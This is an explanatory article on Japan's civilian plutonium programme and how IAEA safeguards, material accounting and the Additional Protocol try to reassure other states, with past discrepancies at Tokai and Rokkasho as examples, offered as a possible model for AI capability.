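# Safeguards, transparency and Japan's nuclear latency: how far they reassured others, and what could do the same for national AI capability

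## Why Japan's civilian nuclear programme worries other states

Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has a large nuclear power industry, about ten tonnes of plutonium stored in the country, and engineers who could probably turn some of that plutonium into bombs if a government told them to. Some of its neighbours worry about this, even though Japanese law has limited nuclear work to peaceful purposes since 1955 and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the country's plants to confirm that nobody has diverted nuclear material. Similarly, a country able to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems may need to convince others that it is not preparing to use them as weapons.

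Specialists say Japan has *nuclear latency*, meaning that it has the materials, facilities and expertise to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not built them. Outsiders can assess this capability reasonably well, because plutonium plants are large and Japan publishes its plutonium stocks, but they cannot see Japan's intentions, which depend on what current and future ministers want. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a country became latent simply by generating electricity or is deliberately keeping the option of building weapons open, which analysts call hedging.

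Japan's record gives other states grounds for both reassurance and worry. According to Masako Toki of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an internal Japanese Defense Agency study in 1995 concluded that building nuclear weapons would only harm Japan's security, partly by starting an arms race with China. In the same period, Japan hesitated before agreeing to make permanent the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. A Japanese official explained that it had seemed better not to declare that Japan would give up its nuclear option "forever and ever".

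### From the 1955 Act to 2026

Japan planned to use plutonium almost from the start of its nuclear power programme. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Atomic Energy Basic Act in December 1955. A year later, the new Atomic Energy Commission published a long-term programme that called for reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel, and for breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn. *Japan's Role as Leader for Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Kazuko Goto, 2012) traces these aims to the country's lack of domestic energy. In the 1960s, the commission estimated that reprocessing at home would cost more than buying the service abroad, but the government continued the research on the ground that international politics mattered as well as price. This is an ordinary argument for energy independence, but a government that wanted a military option could also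 have used it.

According to Goto, natural uranium that Japan imported from Canada became the first material anywhere under IAEA safeguards in 1959, and inspectors first visited Japanese facilities in 1964. In 1968 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato set out a nuclear policy that included a pledge not to make or possess nuclear weapons or allow them into Japan. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976. Toki attributes the delay mainly to resentment that the treaty lets five powers keep their nuclear weapons, but also to concern about Japan's energy supply and some domestic debate about whether Japan might later want nuclear weapons. In 1999 Japan accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

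The industrial side moved more slowly. Work on a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of Japan's main island, began in 1993, according to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the operator of the country's older plant, at Tokai on the Pacific coast north of Tokyo, decided in 2014 to scrap it because it could not easily meet the safety rules that followed the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

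In 2026 Chinese spokespeople described Japan as a nuclear threat, even though the IAEA had found that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities during 2025. The agency's governing board received that finding in June. The same month, a Chinese defence spokesperson called Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons a "real, rather than potential, threat", according to China Military Online's *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat* (2026). In July, after Japan's defence minister had said several times that the country should discuss nuclear weapons policy without taboos, another Chinese spokesperson described Japan as a nuclear-threshold state capable of "rapid nuclear breakout", according to Xinhua's *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line"* (2026).

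China is the most vocal of the states watching Japan, and both statements serve a political quarrel as well as a technical concern. The United States' position is more complicated. It promises to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary (extended deterrence). It has also disliked civilian plutonium since April 1977, when President Carter gave up reprocessing at home to set an example (Bruno Pellaud, *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling*, 2002). Yet Japan signed the NPT only after the United States had promised not to interfere with Japan's reprocessing plans.

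South Korea, another American ally without nuclear weapons, had its own weapons programme until the mid-1970s. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and it has contributed to the debate in Japan about acquiring them. Toki notes that its missile test over Japan in 1998 gave momentum to Japanese conservatives who wanted that debate.

### From spent fuel to plutonium and back into fuel

The route that concerns all four capitals runs through ordinary power stations.

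1. A reactor runs on uranium fuel. While it runs, some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium.
2. Operators take out the spent fuel and leave it to cool in a pool. The plutonium is still mixed with intensely radioactive waste, so anyone who wanted it would need heavy shielding and remote handling equipment.
3. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. This *separated plutonium* no longer has the radioactive waste to protect it. In Japan the plant then blends it with uranium and converts the blend into an oxide powder.
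4. A fuel plant makes the powder into mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, and a reactor burns it. What plutonium remains is once more inside spent fuel.

Most of the worry is about plutonium that has been separated from spent fuel and not yet irradiated again in a reactor. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists 9,911 kg of this material in the country at the end of 2025, and about 201 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel there.

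With Tokai closed, Rokkasho is the plant that could add to the stock of separated plutonium, but it is not yet running. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counted 27 postponements. The government says the current deadline, the end of March 2027, still stands, but the local governor says the operator will "definitely" miss it. Under the operator's schedule, given in IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, rising to 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030. The 3.2-tonne rate assumes that Rokkasho reprocesses 400 tonnes of spent fuel a year, half the 800-tonne maximum capacity that Nuclear Engineering International reports. The neighbouring MOX plant is due to produce its first fuel in fiscal 2030, containing 2.0 tonnes of plutonium. If both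 plants kept to those figures, Rokkasho would separate plutonium faster than the MOX plant could put it into fuel.

Japan has persisted with the Rokkasho reprocessing plant through more than thirty years of construction, and IPFM's *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023) gives one reason that has nothing to do with weapons. The pools at Japan's power stations have limited room, Rokkasho's own 3,000-tonne pool is almost full, and the utilities have to put their spent fuel somewhere. This is a good explanation of the programme, but it does not reduce the latent weapons capability that comes with it.

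### Could plutonium from power reactors serve in a weapon?

Military programmes prefer plutonium that is nearly all plutonium-239, so they remove fuel from the reactor early. Power companies leave fuel in for much longer, and heavier forms build up, especially plutonium-240. By the usual American definitions, weapons-grade plutonium contains no more than 7 per cent plutonium-240 and reactor-grade at least 19 per cent, with fuel-grade in between. The heavier forms make a weapon harder to design and handle, and its explosive power harder to predict.

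Experts disagree about how much harder it is to make a bomb from reactor-grade plutonium than from weapons-grade. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes that almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes will work. It calls reactor-grade plutonium "weapons-usable" and says its drawback is more that it complicates the work than that it makes the weapon less effective. The physicist J. Carson Mark had taken much the same view in *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium* (1993). Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, thinks Mark brushed the engineering problems aside. He rates reactor-grade plutonium as only "conceivably usable", and says that none of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 is known to have used it. He thinks a state that wanted a bomb would choose an easier route, such as enriching uranium.

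Both camps cite an American nuclear test of 1962. The United States announced in 1977 that the device had contained reactor-grade plutonium, but in 1962 that label covered everything above 7 per cent plutonium-240. *Plutonium Isotopics*, a paper from the late 1990s by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, reports suggestions that the material was fuel-grade, and probably close to weapons-grade. Pellaud puts the plutonium-240 content at around 12 per cent. The Australian office later raised its estimate to between 14 and 18 per cent, as Jones (2013) points out, just short of the modern threshold for reactor-grade. The United States has never published the composition. The test is therefore poor evidence for either camp about the plutonium that modern power stations produce.

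The sceptics' case against using reactor-grade plutonium in weapons is weaker for Japan than it would be for a poor country or a terrorist group. The US Department of Energy held that the obstacles shrink as a builder's skill grows, and few countries have more industrial skill than Japan. Sceptics can point out that every state that has made plutonium weapons chose purer material, as the department acknowledged. But those states set out to make plutonium for bombs and could pick the grade. The foreword to *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018) argues that a government that already owns reactor-grade plutonium and has nothing better may choose differently.

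Japan has acted as if the grade of plutonium matters. Breeder reactors can produce weapons-grade plutonium, and the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office records that Japan adopted a policy of blending any such plutonium it recovered with reactor-grade plutonium. The IAEA, however, applies the same safeguards to every grade, exempting only a rare type that is mostly plutonium-238.

### What 9,911 kilograms amounts to

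Inspectors need a unit for deciding how much missing material would be serious. In its safeguards glossary the IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount from which one could not exclude the making of a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The sum for Japan is short:

9,911 kg ÷ 8 kg ≈ 1,240 significant quantities.

A significant quantity is measured in total plutonium, whatever the grade, so the smaller figure for fissile plutonium in the Japanese accounts (6,637 kg) does not apply here. By the same calculation, Rokkasho would add 400 significant quantities a year at its planned 2030 rate.

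Some people take "1,240 significant quantities" to mean "1,240 bombs". In *В Китае предупредили о возможных ядерных амбициях Токио* (28 October 2026), the Russian journalist Andrei Mamaev quoted a claim by Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, that Japan's more than 40 tonnes of plutonium could in theory let it make thousands of warheads within a few dozen days.

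Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, or about 5,550 significant quantities. But 34.5 tonnes of it is in Britain and France, and Japan cannot simply collect it. The rest is in Japan, mainly as oxide powder and finished fuel, which would have to be converted to metal for use in a weapon.

The "few dozen days" part of the claim is less well supported than the rest. The IAEA estimates that a state could convert plutonium in powder or fresh MOX fuel into metal weapon parts in one to three weeks. The estimate assumes that every necessary facility already exists, that the builders have rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and that they have made and tested all the other parts of the weapon. It also leaves out transport and final assembly. The IAEA uses it to decide how often to inspect, not to measure how fast a country could build an arsenal. There is no public evidence that Japan has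 done any of the preparatory work that the estimate assumes.

This correction may do little to reassure Japan's neighbours. One per cent of the plutonium inside Japan is 99 kg, or about twelve significant quantities, and a dozen warheads would change the military balance in East Asia. Even if half the stock were useless for weapons, the rest would be far more than a first arsenal required. Both sides therefore tend to overrate the importance of the stock's size. It matters less than how long the missing steps would take and whether anyone would notice them.

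### Warning time, and the right to leave the treaty

*Warning time* is the interval between the first detectable step toward a weapon and the finished weapon. Other governments can use it to protest, threaten, bargain or arm themselves. A large stock of separated plutonium shortens it because the slowest step in preparing the material, extracting the plutonium from irradiated fuel, is already done. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium into weapon components takes one to three months if it is still in irradiated fuel and one to three weeks if it has been separated and stored as oxide powder.

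Inspectors lengthen warning time by detecting diversion sooner. If they check seals, cameras and stocks often, they find within weeks a diversion that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for a year, and a government that wants to avoid discovery has to take slower and more awkward routes. Even so, on the IAEA's own worst-case assumptions, a state could have the metal parts for a weapon ready before inspectors were due to detect the missing plutonium. When the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office wrote about the issue, the agency's goal was to detect a loss of unirradiated plutonium within one month, and the office called the adequacy of that target debatable.

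Inspectors cannot stop a government from deciding to build nuclear weapons, and they have no power to guard its plutonium or take it away. When the IAEA maps the technical routes by which a state might obtain weapons material, it expressly makes no judgement about whether the state intends to follow one. Its June 2026 finding covers what happened in Japan in 2025, and no inspection can establish what a future cabinet will plan.

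A government may also leave the NPT openly. Article X allows any member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the United Nations Security Council, but it needs nobody's consent. The ban on making weapons and the inspections continue until the notice period ends. The safeguards agreement based on the treaty then lapses, and the plutonium stays where it is, subject only to any conditions set by foreign suppliers.

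North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office pointed out that if North Korea had complied fully with its safeguards agreement, it could have legally continued to accumulate weapons-grade plutonium while inspectors verified the amount.

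## How inspectors account for declared nuclear material

As long as Japan stays in the NPT, other governments can ask the IAEA whether all the plutonium Japan has declared is still there. The IAEA's right to check comes from Japan's *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, which entered into force on 2 December 1977 and covers all nuclear material in the country. Before that, Japan accepted inspection under agreements with individual suppliers. The checking is mostly a kind of audit, in which each plant's operator declares how much material it holds and inspectors test the declaration. The audit works only for declared material, and the search for secret sites relies on the Additional Protocol.

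### From the operator's books to the IAEA

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) describes how the figures get from a plant to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna.

1. The operator divides its plant into *material balance areas*. Everything that enters or leaves an area passes a point where the operator can measure it. A reprocessing plant might have one area for receiving and dissolving spent fuel and another for the chemical separation.
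2. The operator records every receipt, shipment and loss, and reports the changes to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the national regulator.
3. Usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory. It empties the equipment as far as it can, measures what is there, and sends the regulator a list of the stock and a comparison with the books.
4. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a foundation that gets most of its budget from the government, checks these reports against earlier ones and against those of other plants. The regulator then sends them to the IAEA through the foreign ministry.
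5. IAEA inspectors visit the plant, and Japanese inspectors go with them and carry out much the same checks.

According to the Nuclear Material Control Center, inspectors on a visit audit the books, count and identify items, measure some of them and take samples. They can measure a closed container from outside by its radiation, which is quick but not very exact. For a more exact figure, they send a small sample to a laboratory. After measuring a container, they can seal it or point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the camera has recorded no movement, they do not need to measure it again.

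About 81 per cent of Japan's plutonium is fairly easy to account for, because it is at power stations, inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count one by one. Accounting is harder at the few plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or a powder, because there are no separate items to count and every figure depends on a measurement.

In 2025 Japan's 2,177 licence holders filed 4,958 accounting reports, according to the regulator's *Results of Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* (2026). That total overstates the work involved, because 3,750 of the reports were routine returns from users of tiny quantities, such as laboratories that use uranium to stain samples for electron microscopes. NMCC inspectors spent 1,810 person-days on inspections, and the regulator's own inspectors spent 144. Of the combined 1,954 person-days, 717 went to reprocessing facilities, although the Japan Atomic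 Industrial Forum (JAIF) notes that Japan recovered no plutonium from spent fuel that year. NMCC also analysed 169 samples and found no significant difference from the operators' figures.

Japanese inspectors did all of this work, so a government that suspects Japan has little reason to be reassured by it alone. The work gives the IAEA cleaner accounts to test, but the reassurance has to come from the IAEA's own measurements.

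### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period the operator compares the material that the books show with the material it has measured. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Shipments here include known losses, such as plutonium that has gone into waste or decayed. A positive result means the operator has measured less material than its books show, and a negative result means it has measured more.

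Rokkasho's accounts for 2007, when the plant was separating plutonium in test runs, show how the sum works. The figures come from a table published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. The part of the plant that handles separated plutonium began the year with 737 kg and gained 1,880 kg. None left the plant, and about 4 kg went into waste or decayed. The closing inventory was 2,612 kg:

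737 + 1,880 − 4 − 2,612 ≈ 1 kg

The table puts the MUF at 1.3 kg, the small gap being a matter of rounding.

A MUF of 1.3 kg is well below the 8 kg of a significant quantity, but the uncertainty in the balance is larger than both. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when it closes the balance at a reprocessing plant. One per cent of 1,880 kg is about 19 kg, so the balance could not have shown whether the true loss was zero or well over a significant quantity.

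A large MUF is also hard to interpret. Theft can produce the same figure as powder stuck inside equipment, scrap and waste that are difficult to measure, or operators' mistakes. Inspectors who report a suspected theft immediately may wrongly accuse a government because of powder left in a pipe, but if they wait until they are sure, they may miss the deadline for a timely warning.

### What a yearly balance could detect at Rokkasho

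At full capacity, Rokkasho would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1 per cent of that is plutonium, so roughly 8,000 kg would pass through the plant each year. If the measurement uncertainty is 1 per cent, one standard deviation is 80 kg. Even if nobody took any plutonium, the material unaccounted for (MUF) would be above or below zero each year, and by more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

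Inspectors therefore need a rule for when to raise the alarm. The IAEA's advisers recommended a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent and a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a real diversion. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg

A loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95 per cent sure of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

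2 × 1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg ≈ 33 significant quantities

The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller losses.

| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The yearly balance is therefore almost useless for detecting the loss of a single significant quantity. Removing enough plutonium for one bomb would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to 6 per cent.

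Kuperman and colleagues give a slightly lower threshold of 246 kg, taken from a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That figure implies that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. At the operator's planned 2030 rate of 3.2 tonnes a year, the threshold for the same test would be about 105 kg, or 13 significant quantities.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms to improve its chance of catching a diversion. He compares this to airport security, where most people put up with being searched for no reason. Accepting more false alarms would help detect large losses, but would not help much with small ones. If the IAEA accepted a false alarm in one year out of five at a full-capacity Rokkasho, the chance of an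 alarm after a loss of 8 kg would be only about 23 per cent, against 20 per cent when nothing was missing. Better measurement would help more, but the uncertainty would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably in a yearly balance.

For a time the IAEA dealt with the problem by using a looser goal based on what measurements could achieve. Lyman found no mention of this goal in the agency's revised criteria of 1991. He says one could see the change as a tightening of standards or as a way of hiding how poor the method was. The measurements had not improved by 2001, when the expected uncertainty for reprocessing plants was still 1 per cent.

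### How the safeguards at Rokkasho narrow the gap

The IAEA knew about this weakness before Japan built the plant. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) write in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that measurements were never going to be sensitive enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity at a commercial reprocessing plant. Johnson had led the IAEA's work on Rokkasho. The agency began planning for the plant in 1987. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission discussed how to inspect a plant of that size and settled on several additional measures.

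Inspectors were to draw up more frequent balances by checking the plutonium inside the running plant about every ten days. At full capacity about 220 kg would pass through in that time, and 1 per cent of that is 2.2 kg. The calculation that gave 263 kg for a year gives about 7 kg for ten days, slightly less than a significant quantity.

That figure is a best case. A proper physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so nobody can do one every ten days. The plant keeps running during the check, and inspectors must estimate how much plutonium is in equipment they cannot empty. The operator built scale models of the extraction columns and the evaporator to work out how to do this. Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6 per cent for the system that measures plutonium in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which the plant turns solution into powder.

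Frequent balances are also better at catching a sudden theft than a slow one. Someone who took a kilogram every ten days would stay below the alarm level each time and have about 36 kg after a year. Adding the balances together helps to detect slow theft only if their errors are random. If an instrument always reads 1 per cent low, its errors never cancel out, and over a year of full operation they add up to the same 80 kg.

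**Process monitoring.** The IAEA and the Japanese inspectors have their own pressure gauges on the 12 most important tanks, and these gauges can measure the volume of liquid to within 0.05 per cent. The inspectors also receive a copy of the operator's signals from another 80 tanks. Software compares the changes in each tank with the pattern expected in normal operation, and checks that what leaves one tank arrives in the next. To take solution from a monitored tank unnoticed, a thief would have to make all these readings agree.

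About 70 camera systems and more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems follow the material from the spent fuel pools to the powder store. Canisters of finished powder pass neutron detectors on their way into storage. Inspectors use cameras, detectors and a seal there so they do not have to measure the canisters again.

**Design checks.** An undeclared pipe could make every other measure pointless, so inspectors compared the plant with its drawings before radioactive material made some rooms inaccessible to workers. They could not check everything, so they concentrated on the parts that mattered most. During testing, they found that metal sheaths in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel were trapping air and distorting the readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths out at great cost.

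Samples travel by pneumatic tube to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA and Japan have run together since 2005, so results arrive sooner than they would from Vienna. Kuperman and colleagues object that the IAEA shares the laboratory with the plant's operator, which they say creates a risk of tampering. According to Ehinger and Johnson, and to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the IAEA's partner is the Japanese inspectorate. This answers only part of the objection, because safeguards exist to detect diversion by a state, and the inspectorate belongs to the state. Ehinger and Johnson want assurance that the state could not work with the operator to defeat the system, and recommend that each party have its own instruments wherever possible.

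When the older Tokai plant was operating, the IAEA kept an inspector there on every shift. Rokkasho is remote, so the agency relies more on equipment that runs unattended. Ehinger and Johnson still consider trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource. The safeguards also include short-notice visits to check whether the plant is operating as declared. Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such measures had not yet begun, but the regulator's later summary lists them as in use.

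Together these measures make a secret diversion much harder than one would judge from the yearly balance alone. A thief would have to get plutonium out of a shielded, monitored plant as well as hide the loss in the accounts. But nobody has published the probability that cameras, gauges and visits would catch a small diversion, and these measures can't be added to the statistical test as if they made its measurements more accurate. Inspectors can give the least assurance against the slow removal of a few kilograms by people who know the system and have official help, since they can report only that they saw no sign of it.

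A British accident gives some idea of how such systems perform in practice. In 2005 the operator of Thorp, a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, discovered a leak of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the leak had gone unnoticed for eight months, although the operator and the European inspectors had said in 2001 that near-real-time accounting at the plant was "fully operational". The inspectors were supposed to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month. The company's safeguards staff saw the first sign when the amount of plutonium arriving in the measuring tank did not match the amount expected. Accounting did find the loss, but much too late to have warned of a diversion, even though nobody at Thorp was trying to hide anything.

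### The plutonium in the glove boxes, 1994

Japan had its own accounting failures at Tokai. One began soon after a plant for making MOX fuel opened there in 1988, when workers noticed plutonium powder sticking to the inside of the glove boxes. The designers had expected about 1.5 kg to build up in each box, but officials acknowledged in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* (May 1994) that three boxes alone held about 43 kg. The total was about 70 kg, spread over 17 boxes according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994).

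With specialists from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, the operator had built an instrument to measure the powder without opening the boxes. But the instrument's uncertainty was about 15 per cent, which for 70 kg is more than 10 kg. Lyman explains that even if all the missing plutonium was in the boxes, the IAEA therefore could not rule out with 95 per cent confidence that someone had taken a significant quantity.

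The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and measure the powder directly, and the operator resisted. The dispute became public only in May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, disclosed it. The operator then agreed to shut the plant, recover the plutonium and replace the equipment, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg, which could still be more than a significant quantity.

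The IAEA publicly defended Japan. According to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, the agency stated on 25 May that the material was under full safeguards and had never been "missing or unaccounted for". The British government told Parliament that it had full confidence in this assessment. The statement was a reasonable judgement about where the plutonium was, and the clean-out later supported it. But it was too generous about the accounts, because the IAEA had been asking the operator to open the boxes after finding that it could not verify the amount. Friendly governments were willing to accept the agency's judgement, but a government that distrusted Japan could point out that the inspectors had failed to get what they asked for until an outside group embarrassed the operator.

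Scrap from fuel-making at Tokai caused a similar difficulty. According to press reports in the mid-1990s, it contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, and much of the scrap was too impure to measure well from outside. Kuperman and colleagues calculate that, even with an uncertainty of 10 per cent, someone would have had to take more than six significant quantities before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough for laboratory analysis, but Kuperman and colleagues found almost no public information about its results.

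### The 206 kg shortfall, 2003

On 28 January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since opening in 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the government had informed the IAEA and denied that anyone had removed plutonium illegally. The shortfall was nearly 26 significant quantities, or about 3 per cent of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted.

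The figure was a *shipper/receiver difference*, which is a different kind of discrepancy from MUF. It is the amount of plutonium that power companies calculated was in their spent fuel, minus the amount that the reprocessing plant measured after dissolving the fuel. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel assembly, so the companies estimate it from how long the fuel was in the reactor and at what power. If the estimates are too high, some plutonium appears to be missing even though it never existed.

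A group from the government, the operator and the IAEA went through the possible causes. Japan's science ministry, in a report of April 2003, accounted for 147 kg of the 206 kg:

- 106 kg had gone into liquid waste as fine solids. The plant washed them off its filters straight into the waste tanks, and they never passed through the tank where it measured incoming plutonium.
- 29 kg had decayed before the fuel was dissolved. The plant had corrected for decay only since 1994.
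- 12 kg was still stuck to pieces of the metal tubes that had held the fuel.

The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9 per cent of all the plutonium processed, and the ministry judged that errors in measurement and calculation could explain a difference that size. The IAEA confirmed the revised figures. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) quoted the ministry as attributing the discrepancy to a computational error, but by the ministry's own account most of the discrepancy was real plutonium in places where the plant had not measured it properly.

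Lyman doubts the explanation's precision, asking how the ministry could arrive at figures exact to the kilogram when plutonium in waste and on metal tubes is hard to measure. His objection is fair, but it is not evidence that anyone took the plutonium, and the causes given are plausible. Ehinger and Johnson describe the same problem at a small German plant that closed in 1990, where the operator filtered its samples before analysis and so missed plutonium in undissolved fuel.

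The delay is harder to defend. The IAEA had inspected Tokai since 1977, but according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, it did not reach agreement with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996. The corrected accounts came seven years later, and the ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long. Throughout, the IAEA said it was confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. It based this on seals, cameras and inspections as well as on the accounts. Tokai was a much smaller plant than Rokkasho, and the government cooperated. In both Tokai cases, inspectors had a good idea where the plutonium was years before they could show it with numbers.

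### Three reactors that nobody can inspect normally

Inspectors cannot take a normal inventory in three of the six reactor units at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, because the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 led to severe core damage in Units 1, 2 and 3. The power cut also stopped some of the IAEA's cameras. When inspectors returned in October 2011, they found that they had lost track of much of the fuel elsewhere on the site and had to verify it again, including 6,375 fuel assemblies in the shared storage pool. By the end of 2014 the IAEA had verified all the fuel that had been outside Units 1 to 3 at the time of the accident, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

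Inside Units 1 to 3, the radiation was too strong and the damage too great for inspectors to verify the fuel. They can't count the melted fuel as assemblies, and nobody can measure how much plutonium it contains. The IAEA therefore checks that none of it leaves. It watches the buildings with cameras and radiation monitors, and its inspectors can visit key parts of the site at short notice, which they did 28 times between February 2014 and March 2019. The regulator reports that in 2025 these measures again showed no undeclared removal of nuclear material.

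The IAEA's annual finding that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities also covers these three reactors, where it depends on surveillance instead of measurement. That is probably good enough here. The regulator considers it practically impossible to remove the fuel under present conditions, and a government that wanted plutonium for weapons would have much easier sources elsewhere in the country.

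Surveillance will get harder as the clean-up opens the buildings and material starts to move. In 2025 inspectors installed equipment for the planned removal of spent fuel from the pools of Units 1 and 2. The regulator, the IAEA and the power company were also working out how to apply safeguards to the first trial samples of melted fuel from Unit 2.

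## How the Additional Protocol looks for hidden activities

The gauges, cameras and yearly balances at a plant like Rokkasho track only material that its operator has declared, so they can miss what a government hides elsewhere. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to a handbook by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the state's nuclear research body, it emerged after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had left some nuclear material out of its declarations and had secretly been working on nuclear weapons.

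Iraq had broken its agreement, but inspectors spent their time at declared plants. They had few rights to go anywhere else and little information about where to look.

It took six years to agree on a remedy. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how IAEA staff collected proposals, dropped some (such as verifying certain imports) and worked out which of the rest needed new legal powers. Staff put the proposals that needed new powers into a draft protocol in May 1996. By then the agency's Board of Governors had accepted that more information, environmental samples and wider access would help inspectors detect undeclared work, according to the IAEA's account of the talks. The Board approved a model text in May 1997, and each state could then decide whether to sign its own version.

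### What Japan has to declare

Under its older agreement Japan reports on nuclear material. Under the *Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Government of Japan* and the IAEA, it also has to describe much of the industry and research around that material. The declarations include:

- every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map of the site
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if it involves no nuclear material
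- factories that make certain equipment, such as parts for enrichment or reprocessing plants
- uranium mines, and large stocks of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel
- exports of listed equipment, every three months
- general plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years

A hidden plant needs equipment, uranium, buildings and trained people, and each may leave a gap or a contradiction in the declarations. The IAEA can also ask Japan to confirm an import that another government has reported as an export, so a buyer who wanted to hide a purchase would need the seller to hide it too.

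The ten-year plans are useful mainly because inspectors can compare them with later events. If Japan began building a plant that it had never mentioned, inspectors would ask why. But Japan has to declare a plan only once the "appropriate authorities" have approved it, so it need not declare an idea that ministers are discussing in private. The duty is also looser for private research on enrichment and reprocessing, where the government promises only to make "every reasonable effort" to tell the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues show that constitutional limits on what governments could demand from private bodies were among the main issues in the negotiations.

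### Access, samples and secrets

Visits to check these declarations are called *complementary access*. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other place on it at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Japanese officials may go with the inspectors but may not delay them.

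Inspectors have fewer rights outside nuclear sites. On a site they can go anywhere, look around, measure radiation and take samples. They can do much the same at a factory or laboratory that Japan has declared elsewhere, but if Japan is unable to let them in, it may try to satisfy them by other means. At any other location in Japan that the IAEA names, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples, and they can look around only if the samples don't settle the question. The protocol forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose where to go.

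Inspectors usually take an environmental sample by wiping a surface and sending the wipe to a laboratory, which looks for particles of uranium or plutonium. The Nuclear Regulation Authority explains that this works because every nuclear facility releases traces of material, however well its builders seal it. One of the laboratories that analyse samples for the IAEA is in Japan, and the Authority reports that it analysed 66 from around the world in 2025. The protocol also allows sampling over wide areas, but only after the Board has approved the technique.

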